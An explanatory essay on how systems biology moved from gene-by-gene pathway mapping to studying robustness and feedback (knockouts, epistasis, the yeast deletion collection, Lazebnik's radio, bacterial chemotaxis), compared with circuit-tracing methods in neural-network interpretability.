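# How systems biology moved beyond pathway mapping, and what carries over to interpreting neural networks

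## Pathways in cells and circuits in neural networks

Systems biology is the study of how a cell's molecules together produce the cell's behavior. It took shape from the late 1990s, when many molecular biologists had come to doubt that they could explain cells by tracing one gene and one pathway at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim. Its researchers look inside trained neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, for the mechanisms that produce their output. They do much of this by breaking a network into small pieces and tracing how the pieces connect, and several of them describe the work in biological terms. Biologists' experience with pathways could save interpretability researchers some wasted effort if the comparison is sound, but the comparison could mislead them if it is only a manner of speaking.

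### Genes, proteins and pathways

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for making a protein. Some proteins form a cell's structures, some carry signals, and some, called enzymes, speed up particular chemical reactions. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, but a liver cell differs from a nerve cell because the two make different proteins in different amounts. Gene regulation is the control of when, where and in what amount each gene's product is made. *Gene Expression*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), compares the process to a combined on/off switch and volume control, and notes that the products of many genes regulate other genes.

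A phenotype is an observable trait of a cell or organism, such as growth rate or a disease. It depends on the surroundings as well as the genes, so a mutant mould can grow well on one food but starve on another. In a knockout, researchers remove or disable a gene to see what changes. If mice without a certain gene go blind, their sight depends on that gene in some way, but the knockout alone does not show what the gene's protein does in the eye. Some genes are hard to study this way because an embryo cannot develop without them. Science News Explores' *Why scientists sometimes ‘knock out’ genes* describes an alternative for these genes, the conditional knockout, which disables a gene only at a chosen time or in one part of the body.

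A pathway is an ordered chain of molecular steps, each acting on the next, that biologists use to explain a cell function. NHGRI lists three well-known kinds: metabolic pathways, which build molecules or break them down; gene-regulation pathways, which turn genes on and off; and signal transduction pathways, which carry a signal from the cell's surface to its interior. The institute also warns that most pathways do not simply start at one point and end at another. For decades, though, geneticists looked for simple chains, and they had a very good method for finding them.

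### Ordering a pathway with mutants

The method goes back to George Beadle and Edward Tatum at Stanford University. Geneticists of their day usually started from a known hereditary trait and searched for the chemistry behind it. Beadle and Tatum (1941) argued in *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora* that this approach limited geneticists to mutations that the organism survives, and favoured visible traits, which often depend on reactions too complex to analyse.

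Beadle and Tatum started from the chemistry instead, using the bread mould *Neurospora*, which can live on sugar, minerals and a single vitamin because its enzymes make everything else it needs. It also carries only one copy of each gene for most of its life, so no second copy can hide the effect of a mutation. They damaged the mould's DNA with X-rays and looked for strains that could no longer grow on this minimal diet. As Macmillan's *Experiments on bread mold established that genes determine enzymes* recounts, they could rescue each mutant strain by adding one particular compound to its food. This suggested that each mutation had disabled one enzyme needed to make that compound.

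This became the "one gene, one enzyme" hypothesis, which by NHGRI's account earned the two men a share of the 1958 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Biologists now know many exceptions to it, as LibreTexts' *The Function of Genes* acknowledges. Beadle and Tatum had allowed for such exceptions, expecting gene control to range from one-to-one relations to relations of great complexity.

Two of their colleagues, Adrian Srb and Norman Horowitz, then used mutants to work out a whole chain. Srb and Horowitz (1944), in *The ornithine cycle in Neurospora and its genetic control*, studied strains that could not grow without arginine, one of the building blocks of protein. The mould makes arginine in three steps, each with its own enzyme:

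precursor → ornithine → citrulline → arginine

They fed the strains one compound at a time. The figures below, from Macmillan, are the mould's dry weight after five days. The last row is for a double mutant, bred by crossing the two strains above it.

| Strain | Nothing added | Ornithine added | Citrulline added | Arginine added | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34105 | 1.1 | 25.5 | 30.0 | 33.2 | precursor → ornithine |
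| 33442 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 42.7 | 43.8 | ornithine → citrulline |
| 36703 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.4 | citrulline → arginine |
| 33442 × 36703 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | the last two |

Citrulline restores the growth of strain 33442 but ornithine hardly does at all, so ornithine must come before citrulline in the chain. If the order were reversed, the strain would have to turn citrulline into ornithine on the way to arginine, and ornithine would restore its growth too. Strain 36703 grows only on arginine itself, so its fault is at the final step.

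The double mutant behaves like 36703. Citrulline bypasses the first block, but the second still prevents growth, so the later block determines which foods work. When one mutation masks another in this way, geneticists call it epistasis. The result also fits the idea that both genes act in a single chain. If they had belonged to separate routes, each sufficient to make arginine, each single mutant would have grown without added nutrients and only the double mutant would have failed to grow.

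Feeding experiments require the biologist to know the intermediates already. Double mutants can show the order of the steps without that knowledge, provided the two single mutants look different from each other, according to a lecture from the University of Washington's *Genetic analysis* (1999). The University of Maryland's *Genetic interactions and epistasis* gives maize pigment as an example. Kernels with a faulty *a1* gene are colourless, and kernels with a faulty *bz1* gene are bronze. The double mutant is colourless, so *a1* acts first. Without its product, the later step has nothing to work on.

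The rule flips when one gene works by restraining another. The Washington lecture gives the example of Rb and E2F, two genes that control whether a cell begins to copy its DNA. Cells without Rb start copying, but cells without E2F do not. Cells without either gene also do not copy, as in the E2F mutant, which here means that E2F acts later. Rb restrains E2F, so removing Rb has no effect when E2F is already missing. A biologist therefore has to know what kind of pathway is involved before using a double mutant to work out the order of its steps.

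The logic also works only if the mutations abolish each gene's function completely. In 1987 geneticists studying the worm *C. elegans* combined mutations in two genes with opposite effects on the vulva, the opening through which the worm lays eggs. Both mutations left some function intact. Some double mutants had no vulva and others had extra ones, so the order of the two genes in the pathway was unclear. When geneticists later used more severe mutations in the same genes, every double mutant lacked a vulva. Strain 33442 in the table has a milder version of this problem. It grew slightly with nothing added, probably because a little of the enzyme still worked.

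### Weights, neurons and layers

A neural network is a calculation that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The basic unit borrows the name "neuron" from the brain, but it is a line of arithmetic. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

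One common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of f is the neuron's activation, a. A neuron excites another through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the network's input.

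A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes its two main kinds of layer. One contains neurons and processes each token position separately. The other, the attention layer, moves information between positions. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head calculates how much to draw on each earlier token, then brings over a blend of their information in those proportions. For instance, a head might bring a person's name to the position of the pronoun "she". Both kinds of layer add their results to a running list of numbers for each token, which all later layers can read, so a late layer receives contributions directly from many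 earlier ones.

Training sets the weights. The network starts with random ones and predicts the next token of a text, and a formula turns the error into a single number, the loss L. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, how much the loss would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this over enormous amounts of text. No engineer decides what a particular neuron should do, so researchers have to investigate the finished network to find out.

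### Features, circuits and interventions

Early work on image classifiers suggested that a neuron might encode one visual attribute, such as *red* or *vertical edge*, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025). But neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that each one takes part in several seemingly unrelated jobs. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons as a pattern of activation. Each pattern is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles, and these interfere with each other only a little.

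A feature is a property of the input or computation that a neural network represents internally. Researchers also use the word for the internal pattern that represents the property, and Williams and colleagues object that this conflates what a model represents with the part of it that does the representing. A circuit is a set of connected components or features said to carry out one computation. The idea became popular with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find. Like a pathway, a circuit is a proposed explanation that experiments may overturn.

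Researchers test such explanations with interventions such as ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. For example, they might set an attention head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, is more selective. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researcher first runs the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the Dallas sentence again, overwrites one component's activation with the stored Oakland value, and lets the rest of the calculation proceed. If the answer shifts towards "Sacramento", that component carries information about which place is in question.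 When Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap with whole groups of features, the model did answer "Sacramento". The choice of sentences limits what the test can find. Both sentences ask for a capital, so a component that represents only "capital" would have much the same activation in both runs, and patching it would change little.

### An analogy still to be tested

The fullest list of parallels is in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) by Chris Olah, a central figure in the circuits approach. Olah compares polysemantic neurons to pleiotropic genes, which have several unrelated effects, and a whole neural network to a transcription network, the web of genes that switch one another on and off. In a passage on evolution, he compares features to genes that compete for a place in the network during training. He published the list as a rough note and advised readers to take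 it "with a big grain of salt".

He also co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 paper, which makes the analogy in its title. Lindsey and colleagues justify it on the grounds that evolution and training are both simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms. They compare features to cells but caution against taking this too literally, because biologists know what a cell is while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". *Interpretability through two lenses* explicitly matches circuits to pathways, likening researchers who break models into components to biologists who map cellular pathways. The essayist would like to see more work in the style of physics, so the comparison appeals to critics of the approach as well as to its practitioners.

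| In biology | In a neural network | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| evolution | training | Olah's note; Lindsey and colleagues |
| DNA | weights | Olah's note |
| gene, or the protein it encodes | neuron or feature | Olah's note, for genes only |
| cell | feature | Lindsey and colleagues |
| pathway | circuit | *Interpretability through two lenses* |
| knockout | ablation | similar experiments |
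| phenotype | behaviour | similar experiments |

Olah's list does not include the last two pairs, which are based on similarities in experimental procedure. Williams and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers infer a component's role by intervening on it and observing the model's behaviour. Geneticists similarly infer a gene's role by mutating it and observing the phenotype. Activation patching resembles feeding citrulline to a mould that cannot make it, because in both cases the experimenter supplies an intermediate product and checks whether the later steps can complete the process.

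The correspondences in the middle of the table are less settled. A feature corresponds to a gene in one text and to a cell in another, and in Olah's note the gene corresponds sometimes to a neuron and sometimes to a feature. This matters for borrowing methods, because a gene is a definite stretch of DNA that a biologist can delete, whereas a feature is a pattern that researchers must first find with tools that only approximate the original network. Any error in identifying the pattern makes the ablation less precise.

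Even a clean ablation would answer a somewhat different question from a gene knockout. Geneticists needed double mutants to learn which step in a pathway came first. In a neural network, the layers largely fix the order in advance, and researchers can read every weight. Ablating two components together is therefore more useful for finding out whether they belong to one chain or whether each can compensate for the loss of the other.

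## Until 2002: why mapping pathways gene by gene stalled

Beadle and Tatum's method depends on mutants that visibly fail, like the moulds that could not grow without arginine. From the late 1980s geneticists could disable chosen genes in mice, and by 2002 they had deleted almost every gene in yeast. Many of the mutants did not visibly fail, while others failed in too many ways, or in one strain but not another. Some biologists began to suspect that mapping had stalled as much because of the method as because of the complexity of the cell.

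### Deleting every yeast gene

Mouse geneticists knocked out genes conserved across many species, expecting serious defects, and sometimes got mice that looked normal. According to *An RNAi-Based Approach to Down-Regulate a Gene Family In Vivo*, an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of knockout mice have no obvious phenotype. *Dedicated transcriptomics combined with power analysis lead to functional understanding of genes* reports that the biologist Lewis Wolpert used to ask speakers at conferences, "But did you take it to the opera?" He meant that a mouse in a warm cage with plenty of food may never need the missing gene.

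Biologists could measure how common such knockouts are in yeast, a single-celled organism with about 6,000 genes. A consortium of laboratories set out to delete these genes one at a time. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (Winzeler and colleagues, 1999) described the first 2,026 deletions, and *Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues, 2002) described a nearly complete set of 5,916. The consortium removed each gene entirely, which avoided the half-working mutations that had confused the worm geneticists. They replaced it with an antibiotic-resistance gene, which let them pick out the cells in which the swap had worked, and two "barcodes", stretches of 20 DNA letters found in no other strain.

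With the barcodes, the researchers could test the surviving strains together in one flask. They grew the mixture, took samples and measured how much of each barcode remained. If a mutant grows at r times the normal rate, then after g normal generations its numbers relative to a normal strain have changed by a factor of

2^((r − 1)g)

After 15 generations, when the consortium took its last sample, a mutant growing at 90 per cent of the normal rate falls to about 35 per cent of its starting share, and one growing at half the normal rate falls to about 0.5 per cent.

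In a rich medium containing glucose, 1,105 of the 5,916 deletions (18.7 per cent) were lethal, close to the 17 per cent in the first batch. Geneticists had previously known of only 57 per cent of these essential genes. About 15 per cent of the surviving strains grew slowly. Yeast could therefore lose any one of roughly 4,000 genes, two thirds of the total, without any measurable effect on growth in the medium where it grows best.

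The list of important genes changed with the medium. The pathway by which yeast uses the sugar galactose was among the best mapped, yet Giaever and colleagues found ten more genes that yeast needs to grow well on it. They also found 62 mutants sensitive to high salt, 47 of them new despite two earlier genome-wide searches. In these results, a rise in a gene's activity was a poor sign that the cell needed the gene. Biologists at the time took such a rise under stress as a sign of need, as Giaever and Nislow (2014) recall in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*. Fewer than 7 per cent of the genes whose activity rose significantly in galactose proved important for growth there. In a concentrated solution of sorbitol, which draws water out of cells, the share was 0.34 per cent.

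Later experiments addressed Wolpert's question on a large scale. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (Hillenmeyer and colleagues, 2008) reported 1,144 tests with different chemicals and stresses, which found a measurable effect on growth for 97 per cent of the deletions. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) pooled about 14,500 published screens and found a strong phenotype in at least one of them for virtually every gene.

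For that last result, Turco and colleagues counted a phenotype as strong if it lay more than three standard deviations from the most typical mutant, which is a less strict threshold than it seems. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a gene tested in every screen would pass it by chance about 39 times, or in 0.27 per cent of screens. The median gene passed it in 0.6 per cent. The evidence for some genes is therefore thin, but "harmless" did often mean only "harmless in rich medium". A list of chemicals that slow a mutant's growth also doesn't show which step of which pathway its missing gene carries out.

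### Two genes for one job

Some knockouts look harmless because another gene does the same work. Yeast has two genes, *HMG1* and *HMG2*, for an enzyme that it needs to make sterols, which are components of its membranes. (Statins lower cholesterol by blocking the human version of this enzyme.)

| Strain | Enzyme activity, compared with normal | Does it grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | yes |
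| *HMG1* disabled | at most about 17% | yes |
| *HMG2* disabled | at least about 83% | yes |
| Both disabled | none | no |

Losing both genes is fatal, even though the effects of the single knockouts add up to zero. A geneticist who had only the single knockouts would conclude that neither gene matters for growth. They would also miss that *HMG1* supplies most of the enzyme activity, because on an ordinary medium losing it looks no worse than losing *HMG2*.

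A threshold would explain this. Suppose a cell needs 10 per cent of the normal enzyme activity and does not benefit from more. Both single mutants would be above that threshold. If a drug then blocked half of the enzyme, activity would fall to 50 per cent in a normal cell and about 42 per cent in the *HMG2* mutant, but to 8.5 per cent or less in the *HMG1* mutant, which would stop growing. Real mutants lacking either gene are more sensitive than normal yeast to compactin, a drug that blocks the enzyme. The right test can therefore expose a hidden role, but the geneticist has to know enough about the gene to choose that test.

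Redundancy means that two or more copies of a part can do the same job, as with these two genes. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can produce the same output. For example, yeast has two quite different sensors for osmotic stress, and either can trigger the same protective response.

In mice, the related genes *MyoD* and *Myf-5* switch on other genes in developing muscle. *MyoD* can turn some non-muscle cells into muscle in a dish, so it looked like a master switch. But Arnold and Braun (1996), in *Targeted inactivation of myogenic factor genes reveals their role during mouse myogenesis*, recount that mice missing only one of the two genes form normal muscle, while mice missing both have no skeletal muscle. *MyoD* normally limits the activity of *Myf-5*. When *MyoD* is missing, *Myf-5* stays unusually active, so the mutant differs from a normal mouse by more than the missing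 gene.

*An RNAi-Based Approach* attributes the vast majority of silent knockouts in mice to duplicated genes, while *Dedicated transcriptomics* describes that explanation as only partly confirmed. The yeast figures support the more cautious view. Giaever and colleagues found a related gene elsewhere in the genome for 8.5 per cent of the non-essential genes and only 1 per cent of the essential ones. Duplicates do seem to protect the cell, but more than nine in ten non-essential genes had none. Something else must explain those cases, such as a different backup route or a need for the gene only in conditions that nobody had tested.

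Double knockouts can reveal backups of either kind, but yeast's non-essential genes, about 4,800 of them, form some 11.6 million pairs. In the 1990s, yeast geneticists mostly had to guess which pairs to try. They later built robots and methods to test the pairs systematically.

### Many effects, shared parts and different cells

Other knockouts had too many effects, or affected tissues where the gene is never active. Mice without *Myf-5* have normal muscles at birth but die because they lack large parts of their ribs and cannot breathe. The cells that form the ribs never switch *Myf-5* on. Arnold and Braun suggest that the gene starts off the earliest muscle cells, which lie beside the future rib cells and help them to develop. Without *Myf-5*, those muscle cells appear about two days late, when *MyoD* becomes active, and the muscles catch up but the ribs do not. A geneticist who saw only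 the phenotype might well have concluded that *Myf-5* acts in the cells that form the ribs.

Turco and colleagues found a similar problem in yeast. Mutants that cannot make tryptophan, a building block of protein, are sensitive to more than 1,000 chemicals. A simple explanation is that many of these chemicals interfere with the cell's uptake or use of tryptophan, and the mutants cannot make more to compensate. This is more plausible than tryptophan production belonging to 1,000 separate defence pathways.

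Signalling pathways also share parts. In yeast, osmotic stress activates a protein called Pbs2, which activates another called Hog1, which leads the cell to make protective glycerol. But Ste11, a protein that can activate Pbs2, also helps relay the signal that a mating partner is nearby. In 1998 the geneticists Sean O'Rourke and Ira Herskowitz showed that removing Hog1 blocks the normal response to osmotic stress and also causes the stress to switch on the mating pathway, which separate diagrams of the two pathways would not have predicted.

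The same signal can also have different effects in different cells. Bard (2013), in *Systems Biology*, gives the example of Sonic hedgehog, a protein released by a rod of tissue that runs along the back of a vertebrate embryo. Cells above the rod respond by becoming neurons, and cells beside it start to form vertebrae. The gut below does not respond, because its cells lack the receptor. An arrow from "hedgehog" to "neuron" in a pathway map would describe the cells above the rod but not those beside or below it.

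Deleting the same gene can have different effects in different strains of a species, even a single-celled one. Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, compared 3,786 deletions in four strains of the same yeast species under 38 conditions. On average, 18.5 per cent of the phenotypes changed between one strain and another. Some of these differences were due to error. When the researchers remade 16 of the deletions, they estimated an error rate of nearly 18 per cent for the standard laboratory strain, probably because its collection had picked up extra mutations over the years. The rate was below 3 per cent in the other three strains, so faulty stocks are unlikely to account for all of the differences.

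### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik ran a laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor in New York that studied apoptosis, the orderly process by which a cell kills itself. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) recalled worrying as a new assistant professor that others would discover everything in the field before he could get started. An older colleague, David Papermaster, reassured him that every field Papermaster had watched had developed in the same way.

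By Papermaster's account, a field starts with a few researchers discussing an obscure problem at leisure. Then a surprising finding, such as that failed apoptosis can contribute to cancer, attracts many more people and much more money. Researchers propose clear models that seem to explain everything and point to new drugs. Later the models and most of the drugs fail, but researchers keep publishing papers, many of them contradictory. By 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis. They had published more than 23,000 on a single protein, the tumour suppressor p53, and Lazebnik thought its function was becoming more mysterious as the number grew.

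He suspected a flaw in the way biologists approached problems. To find it, he followed his old mathematics teacher's advice and tried their approach on a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway. He imagined biologists trying to repair it knowing only that it was supposed to play music.

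They would buy many working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. They would then remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and study the ones that malfunctioned, much as Beadle and Tatum had done with X-rays. One laboratory would find that the music depends on a long metal rod and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find a radio that works without the rod but needs a graphite object instead. The laboratories would argue until someone discovered a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs. The two parts seem to be aerials for different wavebands. Both laboratories would have been right about their own radios, and they would have disagreed because neither had recorded the switch's position.

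The biologists would eventually have a full catalogue of parts, connections and knockouts. With it they could repair some radios, for example by replacing a burnt component. But Lazebnik's old radio also had parts that needed tuning, and a radio can fail because several of them are slightly off. The catalogue is of little help then, because every part is present and correctly connected.

A repairman could manage because engineers share a formal language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each component, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists drew a favourite protein in the middle of a page with arrows to everything else, and wrote that a "balance" between some proteins "appears to control" a cell's survival. The arrows don't show how much of each protein is present, which can decide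 whether the cell survives. Suppose each molecule of a protective protein disables one molecule of a lethal protein, and a cell dies if any lethal molecules are left over. A cell with 100 lethal molecules lives if it has 110 protective ones and dies if it has 90, but the arrows are the same in both cases.

Lazebnik wanted biology students to learn a formal, quantitative language, as engineering students do. Some objected that cells are too complex for engineering methods, and he replied that an approach that fails on a radio is unlikely to succeed on something harder. Others objected that biologists knew too little to start. He answered that biochemists had discovered unknown enzymes only because measured reaction rates did not match calculated ones, which showed them that something was missing.

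The essay is a satire, and Lazebnik conceded that he might have exaggerated the weakness of purely experimental work. He also chose the outcome of the test himself, though two researchers later tried a version of it on a real microprocessor. The comparison also favours the engineers, because they built the radio from standard parts they already understood, whereas a biologist has to discover the parts and measure their properties inside a living cell. Eleven years later, Bard knew of no protein network for which anyone had measured the interaction rates in living cells. Biologists could have used a formal language to work out which numbers they needed, but they would still have had to measure them.

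### Programmes for a biology of systems

Researchers had already proposed remedies when Lazebnik wrote. In *From Molecular to Modular Cell Biology*, Leland Hartwell, John Hopfield, Stanislas Leibler and Andrew Murray (1999) proposed studying modules, groups of interacting molecules whose function is separable from that of other groups. The ribosome, which builds proteins, is a module whose parts are physically bound together. The molecules of a signalling system may be scattered through the cell, but they form a module because they react mainly with one another. One protein can belong to different modules at different times. The four borrowed terms such as amplification and error correction from engineering, as Lazebnik would soon urge others to do.

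Trey Ideker, Vesteinn Thorsson and colleagues (2001) proposed a procedure in *Integrated Genomic and Proteomic Analyses of a Systematically Perturbed Metabolic Network*. They wrote down a model of the galactose pathway in yeast, then disturbed the pathway in 20 ways by deleting its genes and by adding or withholding galactose. After each disturbance they measured the activity of nearly all the yeast's genes, and 997 genes responded to at least one. Where the measurements did not match the model, they revised it and designed new experiments to test the revision. This procedure can provide information even when deleting a gene looks harmless, because gene activity may change even if growth does not.

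In *Systems Biology: A Brief Overview* (2002), Hiroaki Kitano set out four things to learn about a biological system: its structure, its behaviour over time, ways to control it, and principles for designing it. The catalogue of radio parts lacks the second of these. Kitano compared a list of genes and proteins to a list of an aeroplane's parts, which gives some idea of what the machine involves but does not explain how it flies.

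*The Limits of Reductionism in Medicine* (Ahn, Tewari and colleagues, 2006) traces the general ambition back to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948 and Ludwig von Bertalanffy's general systems theory. The new developments, in its account, were the human genome project and machines that could measure thousands of genes at once. Biologists now had long lists of parts and needed a way to work out how the parts acted together.

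### Had pathway work really stalled?

The best evidence against Lazebnik's pessimism came a year before his essay, when decades of work on one abnormal gene and the pathway it disturbs led to a highly effective cancer drug. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces, which fuses the genes *BCR* and *ABL*. The fused gene produces a permanently active enzyme that makes white blood cells multiply. Chemists developed imatinib to block that enzyme. In 2001, Brian Druker and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who received the higher doses. The standard treatment had already failed in all 54. US regulators approved the drug that May.

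Imatinib's success is consistent with Lazebnik's essay, because early chronic myeloid leukaemia resembles the radio with one burnt component. The drug's effects were less lasting in advanced disease, when the cells had acquired further mutations. Most common cancers also involve several altered genes, so imatinib was a poor guide to how often the same strategy would work in other cancers.

The deletion collection confirmed some of the old pathway maps. When Giaever and colleagues grew the strains without threonine, tryptophan or lysine, they found every gene that biochemists had assigned to making these amino acids, along with a probable new gene for one step in the lysine pathway. Maps of metabolic pathways like those Srb and Horowitz had studied were largely correct. "Stalled" fairly describes work on signalling and development, where pathways share parts and timing matters, but not molecular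 biology as a whole.

Biologists also disagreed about whether the new programmes were a break with the past. Reductionism, as most of them loosely used the term, is the view that we can explain a system by studying its parts. Holism is the view that some properties of the whole cannot be explained this way. Gatherer (2010), in *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology*, counted at least 35 systems biology articles on the question between 2003 and early 2009. Several presented the field as a holistic revolution. Sceptics replied that it was ordinary molecular biology on a larger scale, and a smaller group wanted it to be more reductionist, with more precise measurements of the parts.

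Gatherer points out that molecular biologists explained one phenomenon at a time, usually in terms of genes and proteins, and went no deeper. They never practiced the strictest form of reductionism, in which the laws of biology would follow logically from those of chemistry and physics. Some self-described holists were therefore attacking a position that almost nobody held in practice.

The mildest holists accept that the parts determine the whole but doubt that anyone could work through the details. Gatherer illustrates this view with the 193 genes involved in making and breaking down the spores of the bacterium *Bacillus*. If each gene is simply on or off, there are 2^193 combinations, or about 10^58. A processor checking 10^10 a second would need about 10^48 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. But his example assumes that every gene carries equal weight and that none of them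 interact, so only the number of active genes matters and there are just 194 cases to check. Interactions make the full problem hard, and a biologist who understands them may be able to simplify it again.

This evidence suggests that systems biology was more a continuation of earlier biology than a revolution. Ideker and colleagues still knocked out genes and explained the cell by the interactions of its molecules. They differed from earlier geneticists in measuring thousands of responses at once and testing them against an explicit model. Bard calls the systems approach the opposite of reductionism but stresses that it builds on reductionism's successes, and Ahn and colleagues present it as a complement. Gatherer expected experiments to settle the matter. Vitalism, the belief in a special life force, had died out by the 1920s partly because it gave biologists so few experiments to do, and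 he predicted that the winning theories in systems biology would be the ones that suggested experiments easy enough to start at once.

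## 1997 to 2007: robustness, feedback and loosely constrained parameters

Unlike Lazebnik's radio, a cell has to work without anyone tuning it. Protein amounts vary between cells, and mutations change how fast proteins work, yet most cells function. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, Barkai and Leibler (1997) proposed how one small signalling system could be robust, meaning that its function persists when its parts, surroundings or parameters change. Parameters are numbers that a model takes as given, such as the speed of a reaction.

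### How a bacterium returns to its baseline

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in smooth runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises as it swims, so runs towards the attractant last longer than runs away from it. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

If an experimenter adds attractant evenly to the water, the bacteria almost stop tumbling at first. Over the next few minutes, the tumbling rate returns to its original level even though the attractant remains. This return, called adaptation, leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change. A cell that kept swimming smoothly could not react to a further rise in attractant.

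By 1997 biochemists knew which proteins bacteria use to swim toward chemicals that attract them. Receptors on the cell's surface switch between an active and an inactive state. Active receptors cause an enzyme, CheA, to attach phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, which makes the motors tumble the cell. Attractant makes the receptors less likely to be active. Two other enzymes slowly offset this effect. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more likely to be active, and CheB removes the tags.

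It was less clear why the offset should be exact. Earlier models used parameter values that happened to cancel the attractant's effect at every concentration. In those models, a cell with slightly too much of one enzyme would not adapt fully.

### The 1997 result in two equations

Barkai and Leibler assumed instead that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. In a simplified version, each receptor has room for one methyl group and can be active only if it carries one. Let M be the number of methylated receptors, A the number of active ones, and a(L) the share of methylated receptors that are active when the attractant level is L. Then

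A = a(L) · M

dM/dt = V_R − V_B · A

CheR adds V_R methyl groups a minute, and CheB removes V_B a minute for each active receptor. Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

A* = V_R / V_B

The attractant level L affects how many receptors must carry a methyl group, but not the activity at which the system settles.

Suppose V_R is 500 a minute and V_B is 0.5, so A* is 1,000. Half of the methylated receptors are active without attractant, and adding attractant lowers that share to one fifth.

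| Time | Share active | Methylated (M) | Active (A) | Added per minute | Removed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Just after | 0.2 | 2,000 | 400 | 500 | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 0.2 | 3,900 | 780 | 500 | 390 |
| 20 minutes | 0.2 | 4,590 | 920 | 500 | 460 |
| Much later | 0.2 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

If the experimenter washes the attractant away, activity jumps to 2,500, CheB removes methyl groups faster than CheR adds them, and M falls back to 2,000. Doubling V_R would double the baseline to 2,000 active receptors, but the cell would still return to that baseline after every change in attractant.

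Now suppose that CheB removed a quarter of the methyl groups a minute from all methylated receptors, active or not. M would settle at 500/0.25 = 2,000 whatever the attractant level, and activity would stay at 400. To bring activity back to 1,000, V_R would have to rise by a factor of exactly 2.5 when the attractant arrived, which is the kind of fine-tuning the older models needed.

The result holds only if CheR works at a constant speed, as an enzyme does when it has more receptors available than it can handle. The speed of CheB must depend on the number of active receptors and on nothing else that varies with the attractant. Methylation must be slow compared with attractant binding. The cell also needs enough receptors. With 10,000, the system above could not recover if the active share fell below a tenth.

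Barkai and Leibler's own equation also allows for the fact that CheB has a top speed, V_max, and works at half of it when A equals some constant K:

dM/dt = V_R − V_max · A/(K + A), which gives A* = K · V_R/(V_max − V_R)

When A is far below K, this reduces to the simpler equation, with V_B = V_max/K. L still does not appear, but the steady state exists only if V_R is smaller than V_max. If CheR adds methyl groups faster than CheB can remove them, methylation rises until no free sites remain.

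Small violations of the model's assumptions make adaptation only slightly less exact. If methylated receptors also spontaneously lost 1 per cent of their methyl groups a minute, the cell in the table would have 962 active receptors before the attractant was added and 909 long afterwards, so it would recover to about 95 per cent of its baseline. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them.

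### Integral feedback

Because V_R = V_B · A*, the equation for methylation can also take this form:

dM/dt = V_B · (A* − A)

The bracket is the error, the gap between the baseline and the present activity. Adding up the changes over time gives

M(t) = M(0) + V_B · ∫ (A* − A) dt

The number of methylated receptors therefore reflects the sum of all past errors. Engineers use the term "integral feedback" for control that acts on such a sum. Proportional feedback acts on the size of the present error, and derivative feedback acts on how fast the error is changing. Only integral feedback removes the error completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019).

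In the example, suppose a proportional controller added five methylated receptors for each missing active receptor. After the attractant arrived, activity would settle at 700. The error of 300 would sustain 1,500 extra methylated receptors, and the correction would shrink if the error did. A controller nine times as strong would bring activity to 940, but never to 1,000. With integral feedback, the 3,000 extra methylated receptors can stay in place even when the current error is zero.

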